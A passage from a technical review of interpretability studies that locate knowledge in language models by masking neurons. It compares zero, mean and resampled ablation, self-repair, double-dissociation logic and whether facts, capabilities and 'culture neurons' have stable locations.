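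They masked each country's neurons and ranked the 16 cultures by how far their scores fell on the held-out BLEnD categories. A rank of 1 is the largest fall, and a culture unrelated to the masked neurons should average about 8.5. Averaged over six models, the target country ranked first or nearly first for most sets of neurons: 1.0 for China and South Korea, 1.2 for Indonesia, Mexico and the UK, 1.7 for the USA and 2.0 for Spain. The result for Iran was weaker, at 3.5.

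Yamamoto and colleagues also conclude that each country's set of neurons supports knowledge of related cultures. Their ranks support this for some pairs, but some cultures lose a lot whichever neurons are masked. A fair test would compare a culture's rank when one country's neurons are masked with its average rank when the other countries' neurons are masked, leaving out its own.

| Neurons masked | Culture tested | Rank | Average rank under other countries' neurons |
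|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | West Java | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| Spain | Mexico | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Mexico | Spain | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| China | Spain | 3.7 | 6.1 |

The first row is the least surprising because West Java is part of Indonesia. The data also support the links between the two Koreas, from Spain to Mexico, and from Iran to Azerbaijan. But masking Mexican neurons affects Spain no more than masking Chinese neurons does, so Spain's high rank in the Mexican results is weak evidence of a shared history. At the regional level, masking British neurons affects other European cultures much more than the rest of the world (average ranks of 5.4 and 9.5), while masking Indonesian neurons affects other Asian cultures and the rest of the world almost equally (8.97 and 9.00).

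Ranks also omit the size of each loss. If masking cut the target country's score by 21 points and every other country's by 20, the target would still rank first. Something like this may have happened in Llama, where masking the Indonesian neurons lowered the BLEnD scores of all the cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that in such cases the neurons may help the model understand the task. Reporting the average loss on the target and on the others, as Zhao and colleagues do, would make these cases easy to spot.

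### The failed replication of CAPE

Namazifard and Galke (2025) introduced CAPE, the earlier culture-neuron method, in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They measured how often each neuron fires on texts from different cultures, using 10 million tokens per culture, and kept the 1% of neurons whose firing was most concentrated in few cultures. Since a Danish text is both culturally Danish and written in Danish, they then removed from this set the neurons that the same kind of measurement on Wikipedia had linked to languages. They tested the remaining neurons by measuring their effect on perplexity, using a separate 100,000 tokens per culture.

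When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated this on Gemma-3-12b-it, most of the supposed culture neurons for several languages turned out to be language neurons:

| Texts | Neurons found on cultural texts | Left after removing language neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 412 | 60 |
| German | 477 | 80 |
| Persian | 718 | 264 |
| Chinese | 3,897 | 2,462 |

Before the removal, masking each set raised perplexity most on texts in the matching language. Afterward, masking the remaining neurons had little effect on perplexity for any of the texts. If the sets consist mainly of language neurons, that would also explain why masking them barely changed the cultural scores, since all the questions were in English.

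The replication doesn't refute CAPE, because the two studies used different versions of the model and perhaps different settings, such as the length of the input texts. Together, the results show how the choice of neighbours limits what a control can detect. If the target is Danish text and the control is Chinese text, they differ in language as well as culture, so a set of pure language neurons will look specific to Danish culture. Separating language from culture requires texts about different cultures in one language, or about one culture in different languages.

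### Why natural text is hard to remove cleanly

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) give a reason to expect collateral damage even from a good search method. They trained small models on about 20,000 simple children's stories, plus 100 texts repeated 128 times so that the models would memorise them. In one version, the repeated texts were ordinary stories. In the other, each story had a string of random tokens attached, and the model had to memorise that string.

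They then tried to erase the repeated texts by masking neurons chosen by either integrated gradients or a pruning method. Masking damaged the model's predictions on new stories more when the repeated texts were ordinary stories than when they were random strings. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but was less effective on the stories.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model can memorise a natural story partly with features it already uses for language in general. Those features are of little use for a random string, so the model has to store it by other means. They support this with a proof for a simplified network with two linear layers, which can memorise an example by reusing the general features or by using separate ones. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and under their assumptions it never reaches a solution that uses only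 the separate features.

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether forcing the memories into a chosen place would prevent the overlap. They let the repeated stories train only one set of MLP neurons (the memory neurons) and all other stories train only the rest (the general neurons). The model learned more slowly than one trained normally. Masking the memory neurons afterwards also harmed its predictions on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on. Although the two sets learned from different texts, both were active on every text, so the general neurons had come to depend on the output of the memory neurons.

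In *LACUNA*, a benchmark with planted knowledge, the weights that hold this knowledge also help process ordinary text, and ordinary text can change them. Knowing exactly where the personal details were planted therefore doesn't guarantee that zeroing those weights would be harmless. OracleGrad partly avoids this problem because it retrains the weights and includes the control data in its loss.

Ghosal and colleagues' remedy was to keep 70% of the MLP neurons active for all texts during training and use the other 30% as memory neurons. Each text always activated the same small selection of memory neurons, and the rest were switched off. Memories of a repeated text built up in its selection, while the shared neurons learned to function without those neurons. With all the memory neurons masked, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one, and its loss on the repeated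 stories rose to about two-thirds of the level in a model that had not memorised them. The approach also worked in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, where it closed at least half of the gap between the repeated texts and new ones.

These experiments concern word-for-word memory, so applying their results to cultural knowledge is a guess. But models learn about cultures from varied natural text, which is more like the stories than the random strings. If the same overlap occurs in cultural knowledge, a loss on neighbouring knowledge may mean that the model has no neurons used only for one culture, or only for culture in general, rather than that researchers chose the wrong neurons.

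## How the method of masking changes the measured damage

Zero is the most common replacement for a masked neuron's activation, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), but researchers can use any number. Their choice affects how far scores fall on the target and the controls, even when they mask the same neurons.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero masking sets the neuron's activation to 0 at every token. Mean replacement sets it to its average over a reference set of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples and computes a separate average for each position in the text. Resampling runs the model on another text and copies the neuron's activation from that run.

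To compare them, write a neuron's activation as $a=\bar a+d$, where $\bar a$ is its average and $d$ is its departure from that average on a particular text. Its contribution to the MLP's output is then

$$a\,v=\bar a\,v+d\,v$$

Only $d\,v$ differs between texts, so only $d\,v$ can carry information about a particular question. Mean replacement removes $d\,v$ and keeps $\bar a\,v$. Zero masking removes both, even though the later layers were trained on inputs that include $\bar a\,v$.

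Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ is 6 on texts about food and 5 on all others. One text in ten is about food, so its average activation is 5.1. A later neuron's activation is $\max(0,\,5.5-a)$.

| Replacement | Masked neuron | Later neuron on food texts | Later neuron on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mean | 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Resampled | 5, or 6 one time in ten | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 |

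All three replacements stop the later neuron from distinguishing food from other topics. But zeroing also raises that neuron's activation to 5.5, eleven times its usual maximum, on every text. This could lower scores on controls unrelated to food, and a researcher would count the loss as collateral damage.

A random-neuron baseline may not correct for the disturbance that zeroing itself causes. Ranking by activation times gradient favours neurons with large activations, so zeroing the 5,000 top-ranked neurons may disturb the network more than zeroing 5,000 random ones that were already close to zero. Random neurons with similar average activations would make a fairer baseline.

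The attribution score should also match the replacement method. The usual score, $a\,P'(a)$, estimates the effect of zeroing. For mean replacement, the same straight-line approximation gives $(a-\bar a)\,P'(a)$. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every text carries no information about any question, but it can score highly on the first formula, while the second gives it a score of zero. CULNIG probably removes many such neurons when it subtracts the score computed without the question, because a constant activation contributes about the same amount to both scores.

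Replacing a neuron's value with its mean can give it a value it never normally takes. For example, a neuron that is 0 on nine texts in ten and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* therefore tries the most common value instead. The effect of using a mean also depends on which texts are averaged. An average over culture questions preserves whatever those questions have in common, such as a signal that the question is about a country, while an average over ordinary text mostly removes it.

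### Comparisons of zeros and means

Replacing neurons' activations with zeros or with their means should give similar results when those means are near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this by comparing the losses from masking grammar units each way. The correlation between the two sets of losses was at least 0.988 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were tiny. It was 0.77 for Gemma and 0.54 for GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero. Since Yamamoto and colleagues tuned their method on a Gemma model, the culture-neuron test is worth repeating with means.

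*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found little difference between replacing whole attention heads with zeros and with means. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the five heads that mattered most for a maths benchmark lowered the maths score by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means (the standard deviations were about 6 points). Both methods lowered scores on general tasks by 1.0%.

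Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a larger effect on specificity. They searched five models of up to 4 billion parameters for the MLP neurons behind six tasks, including addition and science questions. They measured specificity as the number of points a task loses when they mask its own neurons, minus the average it loses when they mask the neurons found for other tasks. Masking with means instead of zeros raised this gap from 29.4 to 36.1 points with one attribution method and from 26.8 to 30.7 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points with the first method, while in Qwen3-4B it barely changed.

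The source of the averages may explain the increase. Li and Subramani averaged over altered versions of the tested task's own questions, such as versions with the answer options reordered. Neurons that respond only to the question format would keep roughly their normal values, so masking another task's neurons would do less harm. The study's main conclusion, that neurons were fairly specific and sets of whole attention heads and MLPs were much less so, held under both replacements.

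Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros doesn't always prevent the damage. Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of the keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their means over a response, and all four benchmark scores still fell to zero. Keystone neurons have large, steady activations, so the most obvious explanation of the collapse would be that zero is an abnormal value for them. The result with means counts against that explanation.

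Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, preferred zeros because means gave erratic results. A reward model scores possible responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Its accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred, so guessing gets 50%. Tanwar and Atanasova trained six models on three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness or both), repeated each training run three times, and masked the most active neurons. Across repeats, accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.8 points with zeros and 18 points with means. (The paper labels these figures variances, but they appear to be standard deviations.)

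The small spread in accuracy across training runs under zero masking may partly reflect how completely zeroing destroyed the ability. In 9 of the 18 combinations of model and objective, zeroing left accuracy within 3 points of 50%, and a model reduced to guessing will score about 50% after every training run.

But the means didn't simply remove information either. A model that had only lost information should score about 50%. With means, one model scored 6.7%, so it nearly always failed to prefer the right response. Another scored 79.4%, although its intact version had scored only 72.1% on validation data.

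### The case for normal values

The main argument for means and resampled values is that they keep the rest of the network closer to its normal operation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes this argument and reports that zeroing the parts of a model that a task didn't seem to need required keeping more parts to preserve performance than replacing them with means did.

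*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identified one way that masking with zeros disturbs later processing. Before choosing a token, a transformer divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. If masking shrinks the vector, this step scales up everything that remains. For one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M, zeroing shrank the vector on every token where the head mattered most. Masking with mean values shrank it on 98.75% of those tokens, and masking with resampled values on 90.66%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the scaling fixed.

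Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on one scale. They compare a neuron's activations on two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If $c$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner prompt's activation minus the original prompt's, then a replacement value $r$ has the dose

$$\lambda(r)=\frac{2(c-r)}{\Delta}$$

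A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, −1 gives it the partner prompt's activation, and 0 puts it exactly between them.

In the earlier example, the activations are 6 on a food text and 5 on a matched text about another topic, so $c=5.5$ and $\Delta=-1$. Zeroing the neuron on the food text gives a dose of −11, a strong signal that the text is *not* about food, when the researcher meant to send no signal. Replacing the activation with the mean of 5.1 gives a dose of −0.8, which is also close to the signal for "not food", because few of the reference texts were about food. A reference set with equal numbers of food and non-food texts would give a dose of 0.

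Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with a value it took on another prompt, but a single draw can be unrepresentative. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged the results because the effect varied substantially from prompt to prompt.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

If a neuron has several unrelated roles, masking it causes collateral damage whatever replacement value is used. Models may develop such neurons because they have to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

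In Tanwar and Atanasova's models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, zeroing the neurons shared by the two objectives lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons found for only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared set was about twice as large as either single-objective set, which could explain only part of the difference.

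In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove one concept from a neuron without removing the others. They define a neuron as a coordinate of the vector that passes between layers, not of a hidden vector inside a module. In GPT-2, they selected the 30% of neurons that were most active on positive film reviews and the 30% that were most active on negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, about twice the overlap expected by chance.

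The NeuronLens paper found that a neuron's activations on texts about one concept tend to follow a bell curve, and that different concepts often have different curves. Its method zeroes a neuron only when its activation falls within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept. If a neuron averages 2 on sports news with a standard deviation of 0.4, the method zeroes activations between 1 and 3 and leaves an activation of 4 unchanged.

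The next table compares this with zeroing the same neurons completely in Llama-3.2-3B. Haider and colleagues masked 30% of the neurons in the penultimate layer while the model sorted texts into categories. The two middle columns show accuracy changes in percentage points. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.0 and scored 53% on MMLU.

| Dataset | Masking | Target concept | Other concepts | Perplexity | MMLU |
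|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | Whole neuron | −93.4 | −66.0 | 12.8 | 51.0% |
| AG-News | Range | −93.5 | −48.4 | 8.0 | 53.3% |
| Emotions | Whole neuron | −79.5 | −69.6 | 11.6 | 52.6% |
| Emotions | Range | −79.7 | −59.4 | 8.1 | 52.6% |
| DBPedia-14 (article types) | Whole neuron | −99.2 | −91.2 | 12.2 | 50.7% |
| DBPedia-14 | Range | −98.6 | −66.3 | 7.9 | 53.5% |

Range masking removed the target concept just as thoroughly and did less damage elsewhere. It was still far from selective in Llama, where the other concepts lost 48 to 66 points. It was more selective in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the task. On DBPedia-14, range masking reduced that model's loss on the other concepts from 15.4 points to 1.5, while its loss on the target fell only from 81.0 to 78.2.

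MMLU would have been a poor control here. Zeroing whole neurons lowered it by at most 2.3 points while accuracy on neighbouring concepts collapsed.

Range masking had a larger advantage when the concepts' activations were better separated. In Llama, the two concepts' activation curves overlapped by more than three-quarters in 42% of comparisons on Emotions, 28% on AG-News and 24% on DBPedia-14. The reduction in damage to other concepts was 10 points on Emotions, 18 on AG-News and 25 on DBPedia-14.

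Some of the selectivity comes from the mask itself. The method zeroes nearly all the chosen neurons on texts about the target concept, because their activations fall within the set ranges, but it zeroes fewer on other texts. Masking could therefore cause more damage on the target texts even if the neurons had no special role in the concept. Applying the same range rule to random neurons would measure this effect.

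Haider and colleagues also tried mean replacement, which sets activations to their averages on Wikipedia text. On DBPedia-14, doing this to whole neurons raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, depending on the target concept, more than the average of about 5.2 for zeroing. Halving the activations raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 3.7.

### Self-repair

When researchers mask one part of a model, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and measured how strongly each layer directly raised the score of the model's top answer. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more, and some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. This happened even though the model had been trained without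 randomly switching off parts of the network, a method developers sometimes use to make networks robust.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after masking single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and masking the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families, though it was usually partial. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. On average, the rescaling of the final vector made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

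Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of cancelling explains self-repair more generally. They had four models judge statements true or false, and in each model found one or two MLP neurons that accounted for just over half of the difference in score between the right and wrong verdicts. They then varied the signal from those neurons gradually, whereas earlier studies had only deleted parts. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. These units already opposed the signal in the intact model, so masking weakened their opposition without any backup having to switch on. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect. The evidence covers only one kind of judgement at one token, so it may not extend to open-ended answers.

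Self-repair can distort a specificity test in either direction. Suppose that without any repair, masking a set of neurons would lower the score on a culture quiz by 30 points and the score on a control by 10. If later layers recover 60% of the loss on the quiz and none on the control, the researcher measures losses of 12 and 10 and concludes that the neurons are not specific. If later layers instead recover none of the loss on the quiz and 90% on the control, the measured losses are 30 and 1, and the neurons look almost perfectly specific.

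Damage that later layers fully repair doesn't affect someone who only wants to use the masked model, but it matters for the claim that the neurons play no part in general language processing. The culture neurons are mainly in early and middle MLPs, so many later layers could compensate for masking them. Researchers could test for this by masking the neurons while holding the outputs of later modules at their values from the intact run. Comparing the result with ordinary masking would show how much the later modules' responses change the damage, though those responses can add to the damage as well as repair it.

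### What to report about the mask

A study that uses masking to test specificity should state:

1. Which quantity it replaced and at which tokens. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, for example, leaves the first position unmasked because the activation there is the same for every input.
2. What value it used. For means and resampled values, this includes the reference texts, the number of samples, and whether the averages were separate for each position.
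3. The average and spread of the activations of the chosen neurons and of the random ones, so that readers can judge how abnormal a zero would be.
4. The random-neuron baseline under the same replacement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean replacement lowered performance by 7.9% for the chosen units but also by 5.8% for random ones.
5. The losses on the target and on each control under both zeros and means.
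6. Whether the model's rescaling steps were free to change, and the result of any test for self-repair.

If the specificity contrast is large when the neurons are set to zero but disappears when they are set to their mean activations, the contrast may have been caused by zero being an abnormal value. Checking this for the culture neurons would take one more pass through a reference set to compute the means, and a second run of the benchmarks.

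## What selective damage shows about where knowledge is stored

A model can depend on a neuron to answer a question even if that neuron stores none of the relevant knowledge. For example, masking neurons that detect the word "Iran" could make the model fail questions about Iranian breakfasts without changing its MRPC score, even though the model still stores the facts about those breakfasts.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* uses a parable to illustrate the mistake of assuming that information is stored in whatever part is needed to use it. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred hammer-damaged computers and picks out the few that can't display video. All of them have damaged video cards, so the card is necessary for display. This doesn't show that the card stores the films, because the result would be the same if they were all on the hard disk.

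### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who infer how the mind works from the effects of brain injury, distinguish two patterns of selective damage. In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one task and leaves another intact, or nearly so. A double dissociation adds a second injury with the reverse effect. For example, one patient read abstract words better than concrete ones, and another showed the opposite pattern.

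A single dissociation is weak evidence that two tasks use separate neurons, because the spared task may be easier. Suppose a culture quiz and a control task both draw on one shared resource, and the unmasked model has 100 units of it. The quiz needs 80 units and the control needs 40. Masking that leaves 60 units ruins the quiz and spares the control, though neither task has any neurons of its own.

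Damage to that shared resource can't produce the reverse pattern. Suppose two lesions leave amounts $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the resource, and having more of it never lowers a score. If $r_1$ is smaller than $r_2$, neither score can be higher after lesion 1 than after lesion 2. So if the quiz score is lower after lesion 1 and the control score is lower after lesion 2, the two tasks can't depend on a single shared resource in this way.

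This argument depends on comparing the same task across two lesions. Comparing two tasks within each lesion isn't enough. A mild lesion might lower the quiz score by 20 points and leave the control score unchanged, while a severe one lowers the quiz score by 40 points, to its floor, and the control score by 60. The task with the larger loss differs between the lesions, but damage to a single resource that both tasks use can explain both results.

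The main evidence for culture-general neurons is a single dissociation. Yamamoto and colleagues report no set of neurons whose masking harms CommonsenseQA or QNLI but spares BLEnD. They may have masked such a set by accident, since masking one of the ten random sets in Gemma-3-27b-it probably cut the QNLI score to about 59%. The BLEnD score for that set would show whether masking it spared BLEnD, but the paper gives only averages.

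The evidence is better for single countries such as China and South Korea. When the researchers masked the neurons linked to one of these countries, that country's score always fell the most. This only compares scores within each lesion, so the raw scores for both countries under both lesions would make the case stronger.

### Double dissociation without separate modules

Many neuropsychologists have taken a double dissociation as evidence that two tasks rely on separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gave a counterexample in an artificial neural network. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network learned to map the spelling of words to their meanings. It had feed-forward connections, which pass activity in one direction, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back.

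Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly harmed performance on abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly harmed performance on concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so the usual inference from this pattern, that the network had one module for each kind, would be wrong. Plaut also found that random damage to the same pathway could produce either deficit.

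Similarly, masking culture neurons might mainly lower accuracy on cultural questions, and masking another set might mainly lower accuracy on commonsense questions, even if the model used both sets to answer every question. Cultural questions might depend more on the culture neurons only because their answers are rarer in the training data.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single route and a single mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. If 1,000 random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two losses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, about 23 lesions will harm the first task at least 8 points more than the second, and about 23 will do the opposite. A researcher who reports one lesion from each tail will appear to have found a double dissociation.

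This objection applies more strongly to studies of patients than to masking studies. A neuropsychologist often reports a patient because the case is unusual, and can't repeat the injury. A researcher with a language model can choose the neurons before seeing the damage, then mask a hundred random sets to find out how often a gap that large occurs by chance. Masking studies lose this advantage if the researcher tries many sets and reports the most selective one.

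### Removing transistors from a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the processor in an early Atari games console and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

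Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 transistors, or 11%, mattered for some games and not others. Removing some of these stopped only one game, so by the logic of a masking study they would count as "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". A pair with one of each would also meet the standard for a double dissociation.

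Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to one game. For instance, only one of the three games might use a particular operation, but a fourth game might use it too.

Still, the lesions correctly identified transistors that the processor needs to start Donkey Kong. The mistake is naming those transistors after the game. Testing more games would expose this mistake, because other games that needed the same operation would also fail. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that removing a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But they don't think locating a function amounts to understanding it.

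A similar reply applies to Plaut's network. The two sets of connections did have different functions, as the double dissociation suggested, and the only error was about what those functions were.

Defenders of lesion studies also treat double dissociation as ordinary evidence and deny that it was ever meant as a proof. In their view, it supports separate modules only to the extent that they explain it better than the alternatives do. The cognitive scientist Chater, who rejects double dissociation as a general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, also thinks researchers should judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

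The label "culture neurons" needs as much testing as the damage from masking them. The lower scores on CulturalBench and on short-answer questions make it less likely that the label describes only one benchmark, but questions about the same countries' rivers and capitals would be a stronger test of the label.

### A lesion aimed at language

The reverse of masking culture neurons is to mask units that serve language in general. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *The LLM Language Network*, selecting the units with a procedure from brain imaging. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and chose the units whose responses to the sentences most exceeded their responses to the strings. These units are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, not neurons inside an MLP or attention module.

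They then masked up to 1% of the units in ten models and compared the results with masking three random sets of the same size. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and QNLI and MRPC are part of GLUE. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's results for each.

| Benchmark | Intact | 1% random units masked | 1% language units masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 78.0 | 34.4 |
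| BLiMP (guessing scores 50) | 82.7 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 54.0 | 41.3 |

Some models needed far less masking than this. In Gemma-2B, masking 46 units cut the SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was more resistant and still scored 54% with 1,310 units masked.

The double dissociation with the culture neurons would be complete only if cultural knowledge survived masking the language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't test cultural knowledge, but they expect a model without its language units to fail every task posed in words, because it can't understand the question. They contrast this with people, who can lose much of their language after brain damage and still do arithmetic or reason about what others think.

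A full double dissociation between culture and language may be impossible in a text-only model. The model can judge grammar without cultural knowledge, but any answer it gives about culture depends on language. A fairer test would mask neurons tied to another body of knowledge, such as physics. If masking one set of neurons harmed answers about culture but not physics, and masking another set did the opposite, reliance on language couldn't explain the difference.

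The study also gives a reason to distrust QNLI as a control. Masking the language units reduced performance on QNLI much less than on two other GLUE tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether a review is positive. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that QNLI may rely on units that aren't specific to language. It's also possible that some models were already doing too poorly to get much worse, since five of the ten averaged only 45% to 51% on GLUE before masking.

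The researchers used similar procedures to look for units behind mathematical reasoning and behind reasoning about other people's beliefs, and found them in only some models. One of the results on beliefs shows how easily a double dissociation can arise. In these stories, someone moves an object while a character is either present or away, and the model has to say where the character thinks it is. If the character was away, the right answer is the old location (a false belief). If the character was present, it's the new one (a true belief). Here are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

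| Units masked | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 75.3% |
| 1% "belief" units | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| 1% random units | 76.6% | 68.5% |

False-belief scores are lower after masking the belief units, and true-belief scores are lower after masking random ones. This pattern has the form of a double dissociation, but nobody would conclude that the random units store an understanding of true beliefs.

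Selective damage may come from a shift in the model's preferred answer. A model that tends to answer with the object's new location will do well on true beliefs and badly on false ones. Something like this seems to have happened in Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, where masking random units raised the true-belief score from 86% to 97% and lowered the false-belief score from 51% to 18%. Two tasks with opposite right answers are therefore a poor pair for this kind of test.

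### Whether a fact keeps its neurons when the wording changes

If a set of neurons stores a fact, the model should use those neurons however the fact is worded. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this by locating each fact's neurons separately for several wordings. In GPT-2, for instance, they found different neurons for the same politician with "has the position of mayor" than with "holds the position of mayor".

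Each fact's score was the number of neurons found for at least two wordings divided by the number found for any. Facts that scored below a low threshold counted as inconsistent. Under all three search methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. With the method of Dai and colleagues, the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B had an average score of 0.03, so only about 3 neurons in 100 recurred across wordings. Even the consistent facts averaged only 0.16.

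The agreement between methods is limited evidence, because all three are versions of integrated gradients and may share the same errors. Chen and colleagues got stronger evidence by erasing the neurons, which they did by setting the associated MLP weights to zero. The next table shows the results for the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B. Higher is better in the first three columns. The first two measure how thoroughly the fact was erased, and the third measures how well unrelated facts survived.

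| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found with one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found with any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those scoring high and steadily across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons in the first row barely affects unrelated facts or perplexity, so they would do well on a specificity check. But erasing them also barely affects the other wordings, so they are specific to a prompt rather than to a fact. Erasing the neurons for every wording removes the fact more effectively but does serious damage elsewhere. Some of that damage may come from erasing more neurons, and the results include no random set of the same size for comparison.

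Chen and colleagues conclude that where knowledge is located depends on the query, and that the attention module selects which neurons to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the query's neurons became less active, the correct answer became less likely, and other neurons changed little. An answer can therefore disappear even when its neurons are intact, because attention no longer activates them.

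The third row counts against the most extreme reading of their results, that no neurons serve a fact across wordings. If that were true, selecting neurons for steadiness couldn't have raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.30 with such a small tradeoff. Some facts seem to have a partly stable location that a single-prompt search misses. The culture-neuron search is less prone to this problem because it summed scores over 12,701 questions, but those questions were all multiple-choice and in English.

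### Whether capabilities have a location when facts don't

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can locate a capability such as mathematics but not a single fact. They wrote 1,000 facts in five ways each and searched GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for the neurons behind each version. The neurons that Dai and colleagues' method found for two versions of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% on average.

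They treat the 37% overlap as evidence against localisation, and it is far lower than we would expect if the knowledge were stored in a fixed set of neurons. But it is also far above chance, because the method selected only about 15 neurons per prompt and two random selections would almost never share any.

Their masking result has a similar weakness, because it counts how often the probability of the target answer fell but not by how much. Zeroing the located neurons lowered the probability for 72.4% of facts, while zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. The random neurons could have caused more frequent but smaller falls, so the comparison can't refute the 29% average fall that Dai and colleagues measured in BERT.

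Huang and colleagues located capabilities by averaging each neuron's attribution score over a whole dataset and keeping the neurons with extreme averages. They did this separately for two parts of the dataset. For GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the two sets of neurons in Llama2-7B overlapped by 96.4%, and each made up about 0.14% of the MLP neurons.

Averaging explains part of the gap between 37% and 96%. If each part held 800 problems and the noise in their scores were independent, averaging would reduce that noise about 28-fold, so the same neurons would rank highest each time. Neurons that handle numbers, answer formats or English in general would reappear just as consistently as neurons for mathematics.

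Finding the same neurons with two different datasets is a harder test than finding them with two parts of one dataset. Searches for culture neurons with BLEnD and NormAd produced sets with a 17% overlap by Huang and colleagues' measure, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. This supports a common core of culture neurons but also suggests that most of each set depends on the benchmark.

Masking the located neurons did more damage than masking random ones. In Llama2-13B, the score on an emotion-labelling task fell from 32.0% to 5.4%, and the score on a coding task fell from 46.0% to 18.1%. Random masking changed neither score by more than 2 points. The maths result is uninformative because the two Llama models scored 0% and 0.4% on GSM8K before any masking. The emotion scores are also hard to interpret. A larger mask reduced Llama2-7B's score to exactly zero, so the model may have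 stopped giving usable labels.

Huang and colleagues also trained only the located neurons. Training the GSM8K neurons improved results on another maths dataset by 22% and had little effect on other subjects. This is some evidence that these neurons relate to maths and not just to GSM8K.

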